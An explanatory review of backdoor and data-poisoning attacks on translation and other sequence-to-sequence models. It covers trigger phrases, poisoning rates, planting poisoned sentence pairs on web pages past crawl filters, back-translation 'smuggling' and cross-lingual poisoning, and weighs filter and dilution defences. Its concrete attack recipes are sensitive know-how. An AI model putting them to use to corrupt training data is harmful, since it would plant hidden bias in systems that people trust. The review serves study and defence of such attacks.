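# Backdoor and meta-backdoor attacks on sequence-to-sequence models trained with poisoned data

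## Sequence-to-sequence models, poisoned data and backdoors

A sequence-to-sequence model is a machine-learning model that turns one text into another, for example by translating a German sentence into English, summarising a news article or answering a question. Anyone who can alter the examples such a model learns from, or the procedure that trains it, can plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase. Security researchers call the planted behaviour a backdoor and the word or phrase its trigger. The idea came from work on images. As Fendley, Staley and colleagues recount in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), the first demonstration on a deep neural network, in 2017, added digital stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, so that the trained classifier misread signs with a sticker.

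### From input text to output text

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word normally has its own token, while a rare surname is split into several.

In the classic design, an encoder turns the input tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder produces the output one token at a time. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, encoded the whole input sentence as a single fixed-size vector. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), keeps a vector for every input token, and its decoder can use all of them at each step. BART, PEGASUS and T5, three widely used models for summarizing and similar tasks, are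 encoder-decoder Transformers.

At each step the decoder gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If x is the input and y₁, …, yₙ the output, the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In Barolo's example, a model that has just produced the phrase "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The output stops when the decoder produces a special "end of text" token.

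Training uses pairs of an input and a target output. For each token in the target, the training program gives the model the input and the preceding target tokens, then slightly changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to raise the probability of that token. Sutskever and colleagues did this with 12 million English-French sentence pairs, and Vaswani and colleagues used about 4.5 million pairs for English-German. All data poisoning relies on the fact that this procedure doesn't check whether the target is correct, so a wrong translation changes the weights just as a right one does.

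The trained model gives only probabilities, so a separate rule has to choose the output. Greedy search takes the most probable token each time, which can miss the most probable sequence. If "A" has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, the pair has probability 0.18, while "B" at 0.4 with a continuation at 0.9 has 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial outputs, extending each with every possible token and discarding all but the most probable few. Sutskever and colleagues got most of the benefit of beam search with a beam of two. Chat systems usually draw the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities.

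Most of those chat systems have no separate encoder. In a decoder-only model, the instruction, source text and answer form one long sequence, and a single network predicts how it continues. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes this as the de facto standard for large language models, though new encoder-decoder models still appear, such as the open family in *T5Gemma 2* (2025). The difference matters less here because a decoder-only model also processes the input first, stores the result, and then generates the output from left to right, as Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Decoder-only*. A chat model also maps one text to another, and an instruction and its example answer form a training pair, just as a sentence and its translation do. Someone who can corrupt sentence pairs for a translator can, in principle, corrupt instruction-answer pairs for a chatbot.

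### Three ways to train

Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses only the data for the task. Most current models go through two stages instead. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge body of unlabelled text by predicting the next token or filling in hidden tokens. Fine-tuning then continues training from those weights on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as articles paired with their summaries.

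Pre-training is expensive. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) puts it at around 500,000 training steps, with up to 8,000 examples in each, over gigabytes or terabytes of text. Most users can't afford that, so they download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, inheriting whatever it learned from someone else's data.

### Poison, trigger and backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice, while a backdoor makes it misbehave only on certain inputs.

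*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) contains a small example. A model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, but it answers Quito if the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Ordinary use gives no hint of the phrase, and a tester would have to guess it to find it.

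Why does the model not just become worse at capitals? Most of the training examples still reward the correct answer, and the phrase is what sets the others apart, so the weights that fit both groups best are those that tie the changed behaviour to the phrase. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, write the attacker's goal as one sum to maximize:

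λ · Σ log p(y | x) + (1 − λ) · Σ log p(y′ | x′)

The first sum runs over clean pairs and the second over poisoned ones, in which x′ contains the trigger and y′ is the malicious output. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums. An attacker who controls only the data cannot set λ directly, but can shift the balance by changing how many poisoned pairs they add.

The poisoning rate and the attack success rate appear in almost every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, and in the capitals example a working backdoor comes close to 1.00. A success rate means little unless we also know how the model performs on inputs with no trigger. The capitals model answers about 88% of those correctly, and a stealthy attack does not change that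 figure.

Poisoning rates vary widely. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) reports that attacks on text classifiers usually poisoned between 1% and 20% of the data. Much lower rates can work against models that describe program code in words. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time at 0.1% in most experiments, though they failed completely at 0.01%. Even 0.1% can be a lot of text, since it would be 4,500 of the 4.5 million sentence pairs that Vaswani and colleagues used.

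The trigger can be a meaningless string such as "cf", a person's name, a grammatical construction or a topic. The choice of trigger determines who sets off the backdoor. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) distinguishes attacks in which an ally of the poisoner types the trigger from those that depend on an honest user doing so by accident. A phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" suits an ally, whereas a politician's name will appear in other people's news articles without the poisoner's help.

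A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, the better-known kind of attack on machine learning. An adversarial example is an input modified to make an untampered model get it wrong. The attacker looks for a weakness left by ordinary training and has to control the input to exploit it. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness during training and chooses in advance what will trigger it, and the input that does so may be an ordinary one that nobody has tampered with.

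### Where an attacker can get in

The open web is the most accessible route for poisoning training data. Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages. According to Barolo, it makes up 85.3% of Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens. An attacker can publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe a more direct method in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

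Attackers can also introduce poisoned data through shared datasets and hired labour. Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Companies buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that an attacker could infiltrate their workforce.

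An attacker can instead train a complete model and offer it for download. The attacker then controls every part of training, including the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and use data poisoning only for attacks in which the victim trains the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, so fine-tuning the downloaded model this way does not guarantee that it is safe.

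Finally, an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training code. Many teams run third-party code or rent an outside training service, and a hidden extra term in the loss can create the backdoor without altering the dataset, so an audit of the data would not find it.

Researchers disagree about how much of this access to assume an attacker has. Chen and colleagues consider control of the training procedure unrealistic and allow their attacker only a small number of altered examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that such control is a realistic threat because the cost of training pushes people towards outsourced services and other people's models. Which assumption fits depends on the victim. A laboratory that trains on its own machines with its own code mainly has to worry about data, whereas a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded summarizer has to trust whoever made it. An attack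 that works through data alone threatens both, so success under Chen and colleagues' assumptions is the stronger result.

### What the usual scores measure

Researchers mostly use ROUGE, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), to check that a backdoored model still summarizes text well. It counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest matching sequence. In the common version, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the two texts.

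Suppose the human reference is "The firm closed its plant in Ohio on Monday", which has nine words. Three possible summaries score as follows.

| Summary | Words | Matches | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm opened its plant in Ohio on Monday | 9 | 8 | 16/18 = 0.89 |
| The firm wisely closed its plant in Ohio on Monday | 10 | 9 | 18/19 = 0.95 |
| The firm shut its Ohio factory at the start of the week | 12 | 4 | 8/21 = 0.38 |

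The first summary is false and the second is slanted. The third, by far the lowest, is a fair paraphrase.

BLEU, introduced in Papineni, Roukos and colleagues' *Bleu* (2002), scores a translation by its overlap with a reference. It takes the fractions of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, computes their geometric mean, and penalizes outputs that are too short. For the false sentence in the table, the fractions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and their geometric mean is 0.66, or 66 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Vaswani and colleagues' best English-German system scored 28.4 over a whole test set. Faithful translations often differ a great deal from the reference, so a high score for one sentence is little evidence that the sentence is true.

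Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A fluent but false statement can have low perplexity because all its words are likely.

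None of the three metrics measures factual accuracy or point of view. An owner who monitors only a summarizer's ROUGE score could easily miss a consistent bias towards praising one company. Standard test sets also rarely contain the trigger.

### Why text differs from a label

Most early backdoor research on language dealt with classifiers, which output one label from a short list. Chen and colleagues mention a set of film reviews with two labels and a news collection with four. A sequence-to-sequence model with a vocabulary of 37,000 tokens, roughly what Vaswani and colleagues used for English-German translation, can output about 10⁹¹ different sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the attacker still has to make the model produce a particular word or sentence. Chen and colleagues see this as the reason attacks on sequence-to-sequence models are harder to design.

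The large output space also gives the attacker new goals. A poisoned film-review classifier can do little except return the wrong label, but a poisoned text generator can insert a word, refuse to answer, or write needlessly long replies that take more compute to produce.

Many different outputs may be correct, which is more important for what an attacker can hide. How much they can differ depends on the task. Sun and colleagues treat translation as close to one-to-one in meaning, while a line of dialogue can have several acceptable replies with quite different meanings. Correct summaries can also differ, since two careful editors will rarely pick the same details from an article. An attacker can choose among several correct outputs, but if only one answer is correct, a backdoor that changes it must make it wrong, and anyone who knows the right answer can catch it.

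That room also makes success harder to measure. A program can search the output for a fixed word or sentence, but if the goal is a property such as positive sentiment, the researcher needs a second model to judge the output, and the success rate is only as reliable as that model.

Some backdoors make a model output the attacker's chosen word or sentence whatever the input is about, which contradicts what a clean model would have produced. A meta-backdoor instead slants the output towards a property such as praise. The words still fit the input, so the result can pass as one of the many valid answers.

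## Poisoned web pages that make a translator mistranslate one phrase

People who read a translation often can't read the original, so they may not notice a fluent mistranslation. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed how an attacker could exploit this by publishing web pages. The poisoned German-English models translated the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees" and the German for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant", but translated other text about as well as before.

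The attacker knows nothing about the model's design and has no direct access to the training set. The attack only requires that the developer train on sentence pairs collected from the web. Xu and colleagues also wanted the model to mistranslate only the targeted phrase. In their examples, a poisoned model still correctly translated a sentence about helping immigrants and another about the human rights of refugees. Only the combination of "help" and "refugees" triggered the backdoor.

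### Turning a correct pair into a poisoned one

The attacker starts with a real German sentence and its correct English translation, then makes a one-word change to only the English, replacing "help" with "stop" or inserting "illegal" before "immigrant". The altered pair still looks like a good translation by most measures. Inserting the phrase and its false translation into a random sentence pair would be easier, but it could leave both sentences incoherent, and the quality filters that developers run on web data would probably discard them.

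The trigger matches more than one exact string. German verbs change form and position, so Xu and colleagues wrote search patterns for the forms of "help" and "refugee" in either order. Anyone who writes about helping refugees can therefore activate the backdoor by accident.

The researchers searched seven public collections of sentence pairs. They found more than 15,000 usable pairs for "immigrant" but only 256 for "help refugees". They therefore kept all 256 for testing and made 4,220 others by machine-translating English sentences into German. An attack counted as a success only if the model produced the exact malicious phrase.

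### Getting past the web miner

Developers collect sentence pairs with a program called a miner, which crawls websites, matches pages and then sentences that are translations of each other, discards pairs that score badly and removes duplicates. Xu and colleagues used Bitextor, the miner behind ParaCrawl, one of the largest public collections of sentence pairs. They downloaded 48 German news pages from the UN refugee agency and their English versions, and inserted one poisoned "help refugees" pair at a random place in each copy. Bitextor's filter, Bicleaner, gives every pair a confidence score, and they set a strict threshold of 0.7. As a control, they repeated the test with the unaltered pairs.

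| Length of the English sentence | Poisoned pairs that passed | Clean pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

The miner also rejected most of the clean pairs, so most of the poisoned pairs probably failed for reasons unrelated to the altered word. A poisoned pair was about a sixth less likely to pass than a clean one, a gap of 7.1 percentage points. An attacker can compensate by planting more pairs. At the pass rate for medium-length sentences, planting about 33 pairs would get 16 into the training data.

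The test probably overstates the attack's success somewhat. Each page was a professional translation of its partner except for one sentence, so the pages were easy to match. A page with dozens of altered sentences might be harder to match. Xu and colleagues also assumed that a crawler had already saved the pages. They support this assumption by noting that Common Crawl often archives blogs, which anyone can create.

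### Sixteen pairs among 197,000

For the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a Transformer from scratch on 196,900 German-English pairs from transcribed talks. They first removed the few correct translations of the trigger phrases, so the model would see only malicious ones. This imitates an attack on a name too new to have correct translations in the training data, such as that of a new disease or a newly famous politician.

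The attack needed very little poisoned data. For "help refugees", the success rate rose steeply between 2 and 16 poisoned pairs and passed 60% at 16, or 0.008% of the training data. For "immigrant", it rose steeply between 16 and 32 pairs. The attacks on code summarizers described earlier failed completely at a slightly higher poisoning rate of 0.01%, but the translator had no correct examples of the phrase to learn from.

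With 32 poisoned pairs per name, Xu and colleagues also got models to add a web address after the names of organisations such as CNN and Stanford University, and to put "fraud" before names such as Mozart and Einstein. They then tried putting ten adjectives before "immigrants", and the five flattering ones worked as well as the five unflattering ones. Adjectives that were rarer in the training data tended to succeed more often, perhaps because the model learned them mostly from the poisoned pairs, but the correlation was only −0.47 across the ten words and could easily be chance.

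Xu and colleagues found that better translators were easier to poison. They compared the Transformer with two older designs, and it had both the highest BLEU score (29.6) and the highest attack success. A recurrent network had the lowest BLEU score (25.2) and the lowest attack success. Size doesn't explain this, since the Transformer had the fewest weights. Presumably, a model that learns more from each sentence pair also learns more from the poisoned ones.

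Poisoned data hardly changed BLEU scores on ordinary test sentences, however much was added. Scores rose on sentences about immigrants, because a poisoned pair is still a mostly accurate translation on that subject. A developer who compared models trained with and without the attacker's website might conclude that the website was a good source.

### When correct and malicious translations collide

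Most phrases worth attacking already appear in the training data with correct translations. Xu and colleagues call this a collision. When the model reaches the place where "immigrant" belongs, it has to divide its probability between "illegal" and "immigrant". If only frequency mattered, then with n_p poisoned pairs and n_c clean ones it would give the malicious version a probability of

n_p / (n_p + n_c)

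Beam search favours the more probable output, so the attack would switch from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding as n_p passed n_c.

Xu and colleagues added 16, 128 or 1,024 clean pairs and varied the number of poisoned ones. The attack's success rate was generally close to zero when clean pairs far outnumbered poisoned pairs, close to 100% when poisoned pairs far outnumbered clean ones, and rose steeply in between. For "immigrant", adding just 16 clean pairs doubled the number of poisoned pairs the attacker needed to reach 80% success.

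Common phrases are harder to attack because they have more correct translations in the training data, and an attacker who works through web pages can't delete those translations and has to compete with them. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021), which poisons translators through back-translation, reports the same obstacle. The word "earth" was very resistant to the attack because the corpus contained many correct translations of it.

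Relative frequency doesn't fully explain the success rate, however. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned pairs, the formula gives one half whatever the total, but success rose as both numbers went from 16 to 1,024. A model may need to see a phrase a certain number of times before it can reliably produce either version. For defence, this means that limiting poison to a fixed share of the examples doesn't keep the success rate fixed.

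### The test on 29.6 million pairs

Commercial systems train on far more than 197,000 pairs, so Xu and colleagues retrained the German-English system that won the 2019 competition at WMT, the main annual machine translation conference. Its 29.6 million training pairs included 6,356 that translated "immigrant" correctly, after the researchers removed any pairs that overlapped with their attack and test sentences.

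| Poisoned pairs | Share of training data | Attack success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

BLEU stays within 0.3 points of the clean model's score and shows no trend, so it would give the owner no warning.

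When 2,048 poisoned pairs were used, they made up less than a quarter of the examples of "immigrant", but the model produced the malicious translation more than half the time. One possible reason is that the poisoned sentences and the test sentences came from the same pool, so they may have resembled each other more than they resembled the rest of the training data. If so, the success rate would be lower on text from elsewhere.

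The attack now needed thousands of pairs instead of a few dozen, probably in large part because of collisions, since the larger corpus had thousands of correct translations to overcome. By contrast, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that in language-model pre-training the number needed hardly depends on the amount of data. Xu and colleagues estimate that 4,096 pairs might take dozens of web pages. At the pass rates in their miner test, the attacker would have to plant roughly 8,500 to 11,600 pairs to get that many through, though a program could do most of the work.

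### Poison before and after fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues also tried poisoning pre-training and fine-tuning separately. First they added up to 8,192 poisoned "immigrant" pairs to the talks used for pre-training, then fine-tuned the model on 361,400 pairs of news commentary with a varying number of clean "immigrant" pairs. Fine-tuning almost erased the backdoor, with average success of 3% at its highest and close to zero otherwise.

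The peak came at eight clean pairs, although fewer should leave more of the poison intact. With four or fewer, the fine-tuned model couldn't produce the word "immigrant" at all. At eight, it began to relearn the word and sometimes produced "illegal" along with it. From 16 pairs on, it mostly translated the phrase correctly.

This result is encouraging, but it has two limitations. The 3% is an average over 13 attacks that used from 2 to 8,192 poisoned pairs, and the smallest would have failed anyway. The average would be 3% even if the largest attack succeeded 39% of the time and all the others failed. The fine-tuning set was also nearly twice the size of the pre-training set, whereas in practice it is usually far smaller. *Dataset Collection and Fine-Tuning of NLLB for German–English Translation* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a large multilingual translator on about 25,000 new pairs. The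 3% result doesn't show whether so little clean data would remove a backdoor. Xu and colleagues advise users to fine-tune a downloaded model only if they fully trust its supplier or include enough clean examples of any sensitive phrase.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data worked much better. Clean examples seen in pre-training gave less protection than the same number mixed in with the poison, probably because fine-tuning overwrites much of what the model learned before. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the released version of the 2019 winner on the talks with 32 poisoned pairs added, and the attack succeeded about 80% of the time. When they trained the same system from scratch, the attack needed 4,096 pairs, 128 times as many, to reach a similar success rate.

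In both directions, the data used last in training had the most influence. That helps a defender with limited time, because a few people can read 25,000 sentence pairs but not 29.6 million.

### Clean examples, sensitive names and mismatched sentences

Xu and colleagues propose several defences, and their collision experiments directly support one of them. A developer can add verified translations of a sensitive phrase to the training data, so that an attacker needs more poisoned examples to change how it is translated. In the small experiment, 16 clean pairs doubled the amount of poison needed, but in the large one, 6,356 correct pairs did not stop an attack with 4,096 poisoned pairs. The developer also has to guess which phrases an attacker will choose, and a translator handles far more phrases than anyone can protect this way. The method makes most sense in fine-tuning, where there is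 less data to outweigh and the model trains on the clean pairs last.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a set of professional translations across 109 languages with little training data. It warns that errors may be more frequent in these languages, where its makers relied on outside vendors and had less in-house expertise to check the work. Attackers may find such languages attractive because the translations are harder to check. *Backdoor Attack on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) describes how poisoned text planted in Malay-Javanese pairs can corrupt the same model's Indonesian-English translations.

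Another proposal is to search for negative or unusual words near names that attackers are likely to target, such as those of politicians or companies, and drop suspicious pairs. This should catch "fraud" in front of "Einstein" but would probably miss "stop refugees". A list of insults would also miss flattering adjectives, which worked just as well in the experiments. Word lists can't be used to distinguish planted insults from faithful translations of rude sentences, and deleting both would leave the model with fewer honest examples of how to translate criticism.

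The most general suggestion is a filter that compares each sentence with its translation closely enough to notice a single wrong word. Wang, He and colleagues (2022) built one and tested it on these attacks in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*. Their program matches up the German and English words throughout the corpus. For each match that occurs more than ten times, it edits the English in some of the sentences containing it, either deleting words from the match or substituting the most common alternative translation. The language model GPT-2 then scores each sentence's fluency before and after the edit. If the edit makes a large majority of the sentences clearly more fluent, the program treats the match as poison and removes every sentence pair that contains it.

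On German-English, the fluency filter cut the average success of one-word insertions such as "illegal" from 89.1% to 20.0%, with no loss of BLEU. Substitutions such as "stop" for "help" fell only from 57.9% to 40.5%, because the filter found just 11.5% of the poisoned pairs. "Stop refugees" is as fluent as "help refugees", so fluency barely distinguishes them. For longer insertions, the filter missed the "immigrant" and "vaccine" cases but reduced the success of the others to around zero. On Czech-English, the success of longer insertions fell only from 78.3% to 76.3%.

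A stricter filter will also remove many pairs that aren't poisoned. *Identifying Semantic Divergences in Parallel Text without Annotations* (2018) used crowdsourced judgements to show that correctly matched sentences don't always mean the same thing. It also found that removing pairs that differed in meaning did not make translations worse, which suggests that a developer with plenty of data can tolerate false alarms.

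The filter would help even if it missed some poisoned pairs. If it caught 90% of the 4,096 in the large experiment, about 410 would remain, fewer than the 512 that gave a success rate of 0.9%. To get 4,096 past the filter, the attacker would have to plant ten times as many.

### Newer filters and language-model translators

Attackers can still reach training data through web pages. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) used Bitextor to collect about 1.1 billion sentence pairs between English and 28 other European languages. Its final filter is Bicleaner AI, but Xu and colleagues tested a different version of Bicleaner, so their pass rates may no longer hold.

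Many current filters are designed to remove noise, but a carefully made poisoned pair isn't noisy. The filter in *MERIT* (2026) compares the two sentences' lengths, punctuation, digits and variety of vocabulary before using a language model. "Help" and "stop" both have four letters, so swapping them leaves the first three measures unchanged. *ParaCLEAN* (Mash, Bohman and Melero, 2026) combines language identification, removal of duplicates and normalisation with a comparison of sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Only the embedding comparison has much chance of detecting a single wrong verb.

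Quality-estimation models, which score a translation without a human reference, look more promising because they compare meaning. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) argues against relying on one such model for every language pair. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), filtering with the widely used CometKiwi made a language model slightly worse at translating when given a few examples, possibly because it left less training data. A developer who cares only about translation quality may therefore see no reason to filter.

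Large language models judge translation quality better than CometKiwi does. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which used data from the 2026 WMT competition, the best language-model judges had an average correlation of about 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.575 for CometKiwi. However, these figures reflect general quality, and a judge that ranks translators well can still miss one sabotaged phrase.

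Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested whether language models could tell when a German translation seriously changed the meaning of an English sentence, which is closer to what a defender needs. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 on a set with artificially inserted errors but only 0.34 on an older set with subtler ones. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and 0.51. Swapping "help" for "stop" looks more like an artificial error, so this kind of filter might well catch the attack on "help refugees". However, an attacker could use a less obvious change of meaning, and the developer would have to pay for a language model to read tens of millions of pairs.

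Many translators are now general language models fine-tuned to translate, and some developers use much less crawled text for the fine-tuning. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google took sentences from the web, had its Gemini model write 128 translations of each, and kept the ones a quality-estimation model rated best. This produced up to 10,000 examples per language pair, and human translations covered additional languages. A poisoned web page could contribute at most its German sentence to such a set, because Gemini writes the English. To poison the fine-tuning data, an attacker would need to corrupt Gemini or the human translations.

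The page could still end up in the pre-training data. The small fine-tuning experiment by Xu and colleagues is weak evidence about what would happen then, because it used a much smaller model and proportionally much more clean data. Developers who cannot generate their own data are more exposed. The 25,000 pairs in *Dataset Collection and Fine-Tuning of NLLB for German–English Translation* came from a free public collection, and the 32 poisoned pairs that compromised the 2019 winner would be only about 0.13% of a set that size.

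## Poisoning a translator without showing it the bad translation

The attack on "help refugees" left evidence in the training data, where anyone who searched for the German phrase would have found "stop refugees" beside it. An attacker can avoid this by publishing only English text and letting the developer's software translate it into German, by poisoning the data for a different language pair, or by building training examples that don't contain the trigger phrase.

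### Back-translation

Translated sentence pairs are scarce for most languages, but text in a single language is much easier to find. Back-translation turns that text into extra training pairs. To improve a German-to-English translator, the developer first trains a reverse model, from English to German, on the available pairs and uses it to translate a large amount of English text. Each machine-made German sentence becomes an input, with the original English sentence as its target. The developer then trains the German-to-English model on the real and synthetic pairs together.

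Clumsy German does limited harm here because it is only the model's input. The model learns to produce the English, which a person wrote. Back-translation predates large language models but still helps them. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) fine-tuned language models with three billion weights on about 1,000 sentence pairs per language. Adding back-translation raised a learned quality score for translation into five languages with little training data by 16% to 173%.

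The same property helps an attacker, because the model learns to produce every word on a poisoned English page. The TranslateGemma recipe avoids this because Gemini generates the target-side text.

### The word that the reverse model drops

*Putting words into the system's mouth* describes an attack that uses this route. The attacker takes English sentences about a target and adds a word, such as "dopey" before "Albert Einstein". An inspector would see a rude English remark about Einstein but no German text.

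The effect depends on what the reverse model does with the extra word. If it translates "dopey" into German, the synthetic pair is accurate, and the model learns to write "dopey" when the German contains an equivalent. If it drops the word, the German input has only Einstein's name, while the English target still has "dopey Albert Einstein". Training raises the probability of every target word given the input, and only the name regularly appears in the input when "dopey" is in the target. The model therefore learns the insult as part of the name's translation. Xu and colleagues planted pairs like this by hand, but here the developer's own reverse model produces them.

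Machine translators often drop words. The researchers gave two commercial systems a sentence with an insult between "Nobel Prize" and "Albert Einstein", and had each translate it into German, French and Chinese. Only one of the six translations kept any trace of the insult. The researchers suggest that the systems had memorized the two familiar phrases and skipped the words between them.

The paper compares two methods, injection and smuggling. Injection adds the word to real sentences and relies on chance for the reverse translator to omit it. Smuggling runs each poisoned sentence through a reverse translator and keeps it only if the German contains the name but nothing that corresponds to the added word. Few sentences pass, so a language model writes new endings for the openings of those that do, and the new sentences go through the same test.

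The main experiment used about 200,000 German-English pairs from talks and as many English news sentences, plus 1,024 poisoned sentences.

| Target and added word | Clean mentions of the target | Injected sentences that pass the test | Success of injection | Success of smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein, "dopey" | 21 | 6.8% | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| Van Gogh, "madman" | 14 | 19.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
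| cigarette, "wholesome" | 77 | 1.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| earth, "flat" | 342 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The many correct translations of "earth" protect it from injection, and the clean data also contains "flat" 293 times. Only about 32 of the 1,024 injected sentences lost the word "flat" when translated into German. The other 992 or so correctly taught the model to use "flat" in English when the German also contains it. With smuggling, all 1,024 pairs were false, or about three for every clean mention of "earth".

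Einstein appears only 21 times in the clean data, and injection already produced about 70 false pairs, so smuggling had less to add. Injection can also work without dropped words, since 1,024 English targets containing "dopey Albert Einstein" make the phrase seem like normal English. This may be why "wholesome cigarette" did so well with only about 17 false pairs.

None of this explains why success on Einstein fell by 18 points, and the paper offers no reason. The test set had 139 sentences, so the gap is about 26 translations. That is probably too large to come from the choice of test sentences alone, though another training run might have given different figures. One possible cause is that the smuggled sentences were less varied, since they started from a limited set of openings, while the injected ones came from across the web. The model writes from left to right and has to choose "dopey"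 before it reaches the name, so it may have learned to do so only after certain openings. The researchers did find that adding the word after the name works better, because the words just before it are then always the same.

Smuggling clearly outperformed injection in a larger test with 5 million sentence pairs and 5 million English sentences, in which Einstein appeared 724 times. Injecting 1,024 sentences succeeded 0.7% of the time, whereas smuggling had noticeable success with 256 or more. The poisoned model's BLEU score was 33.5, compared with 33.1 for the clean model. The attacker didn't need the developer's reverse model, since choosing sentences with Google Translate worked nearly as well.

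Languages with little data are probably more exposed. Bathla and colleagues trained their models on about 1,000 pairs and, in the main comparison, 40,000 single-language sentences in each language, so most names would have few clean mentions to offset the poisoned ones. They did not test an attack.

### Diluting or filtering the synthetic pairs

The defence in *Putting words into the system's mouth* is to repeat the clean sentence pairs during training so that the back-translated pairs have less influence. In the larger test, with the clean pairs repeated eight times, injection fell to zero but smuggling still succeeded 43% of the time. In the small experiment, repeating them enough to help lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points. That experiment's clean pairs came from talks and its test sentences from news, so the loss might be smaller for a developer whose clean pairs match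 the intended use.

Wang and colleagues' 2022 fluency filter did better because it examines the synthetic pairs after back-translation has produced the false translation. It cut the average success rate of smuggling from 63.8% to 10.7% on German-English and from 63.8% to 32.3% on Czech-English, without lowering BLEU scores. On German-English it caught 78% of the poisoned pairs, but about three quarters of the pairs it removed were clean.

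### Poison in one language pair, damage in another

That filter depends on a good language model for the target language, and many languages don't have one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*. They poisoned Malay-Javanese sentence pairs and measured the effect on Indonesian-to-English translation, without changing any Indonesian-English data.

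The attacked model was a single Transformer that translates between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil, in all 30 directions. The six languages share one vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and one set of weights, and tags mark which language is which. Malay and Indonesian have many words in common, such as "tua" ("old"), which the model represents with the same vectors in both languages. Suppose the model learns from poisoned Malay-Javanese pairs to translate "tua" as the English word "new". Training changes the vectors for "tua" and the weights that process them, which the model also uses when it translates from Indonesian. Normally, the language tags and surrounding words would let the model distinguish the Malay "tua" from the Indonesian one. Wang and colleagues argue that with enough poisoned data, the model relies on the word itself and ignores both.

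An experiment with Tamil supports this explanation. When the poison was in Tamil-Javanese pairs, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian, but never from English into Indonesian. Tamil has its own script, so a Tamil trigger shares no tokens with its equivalents in the other five languages.

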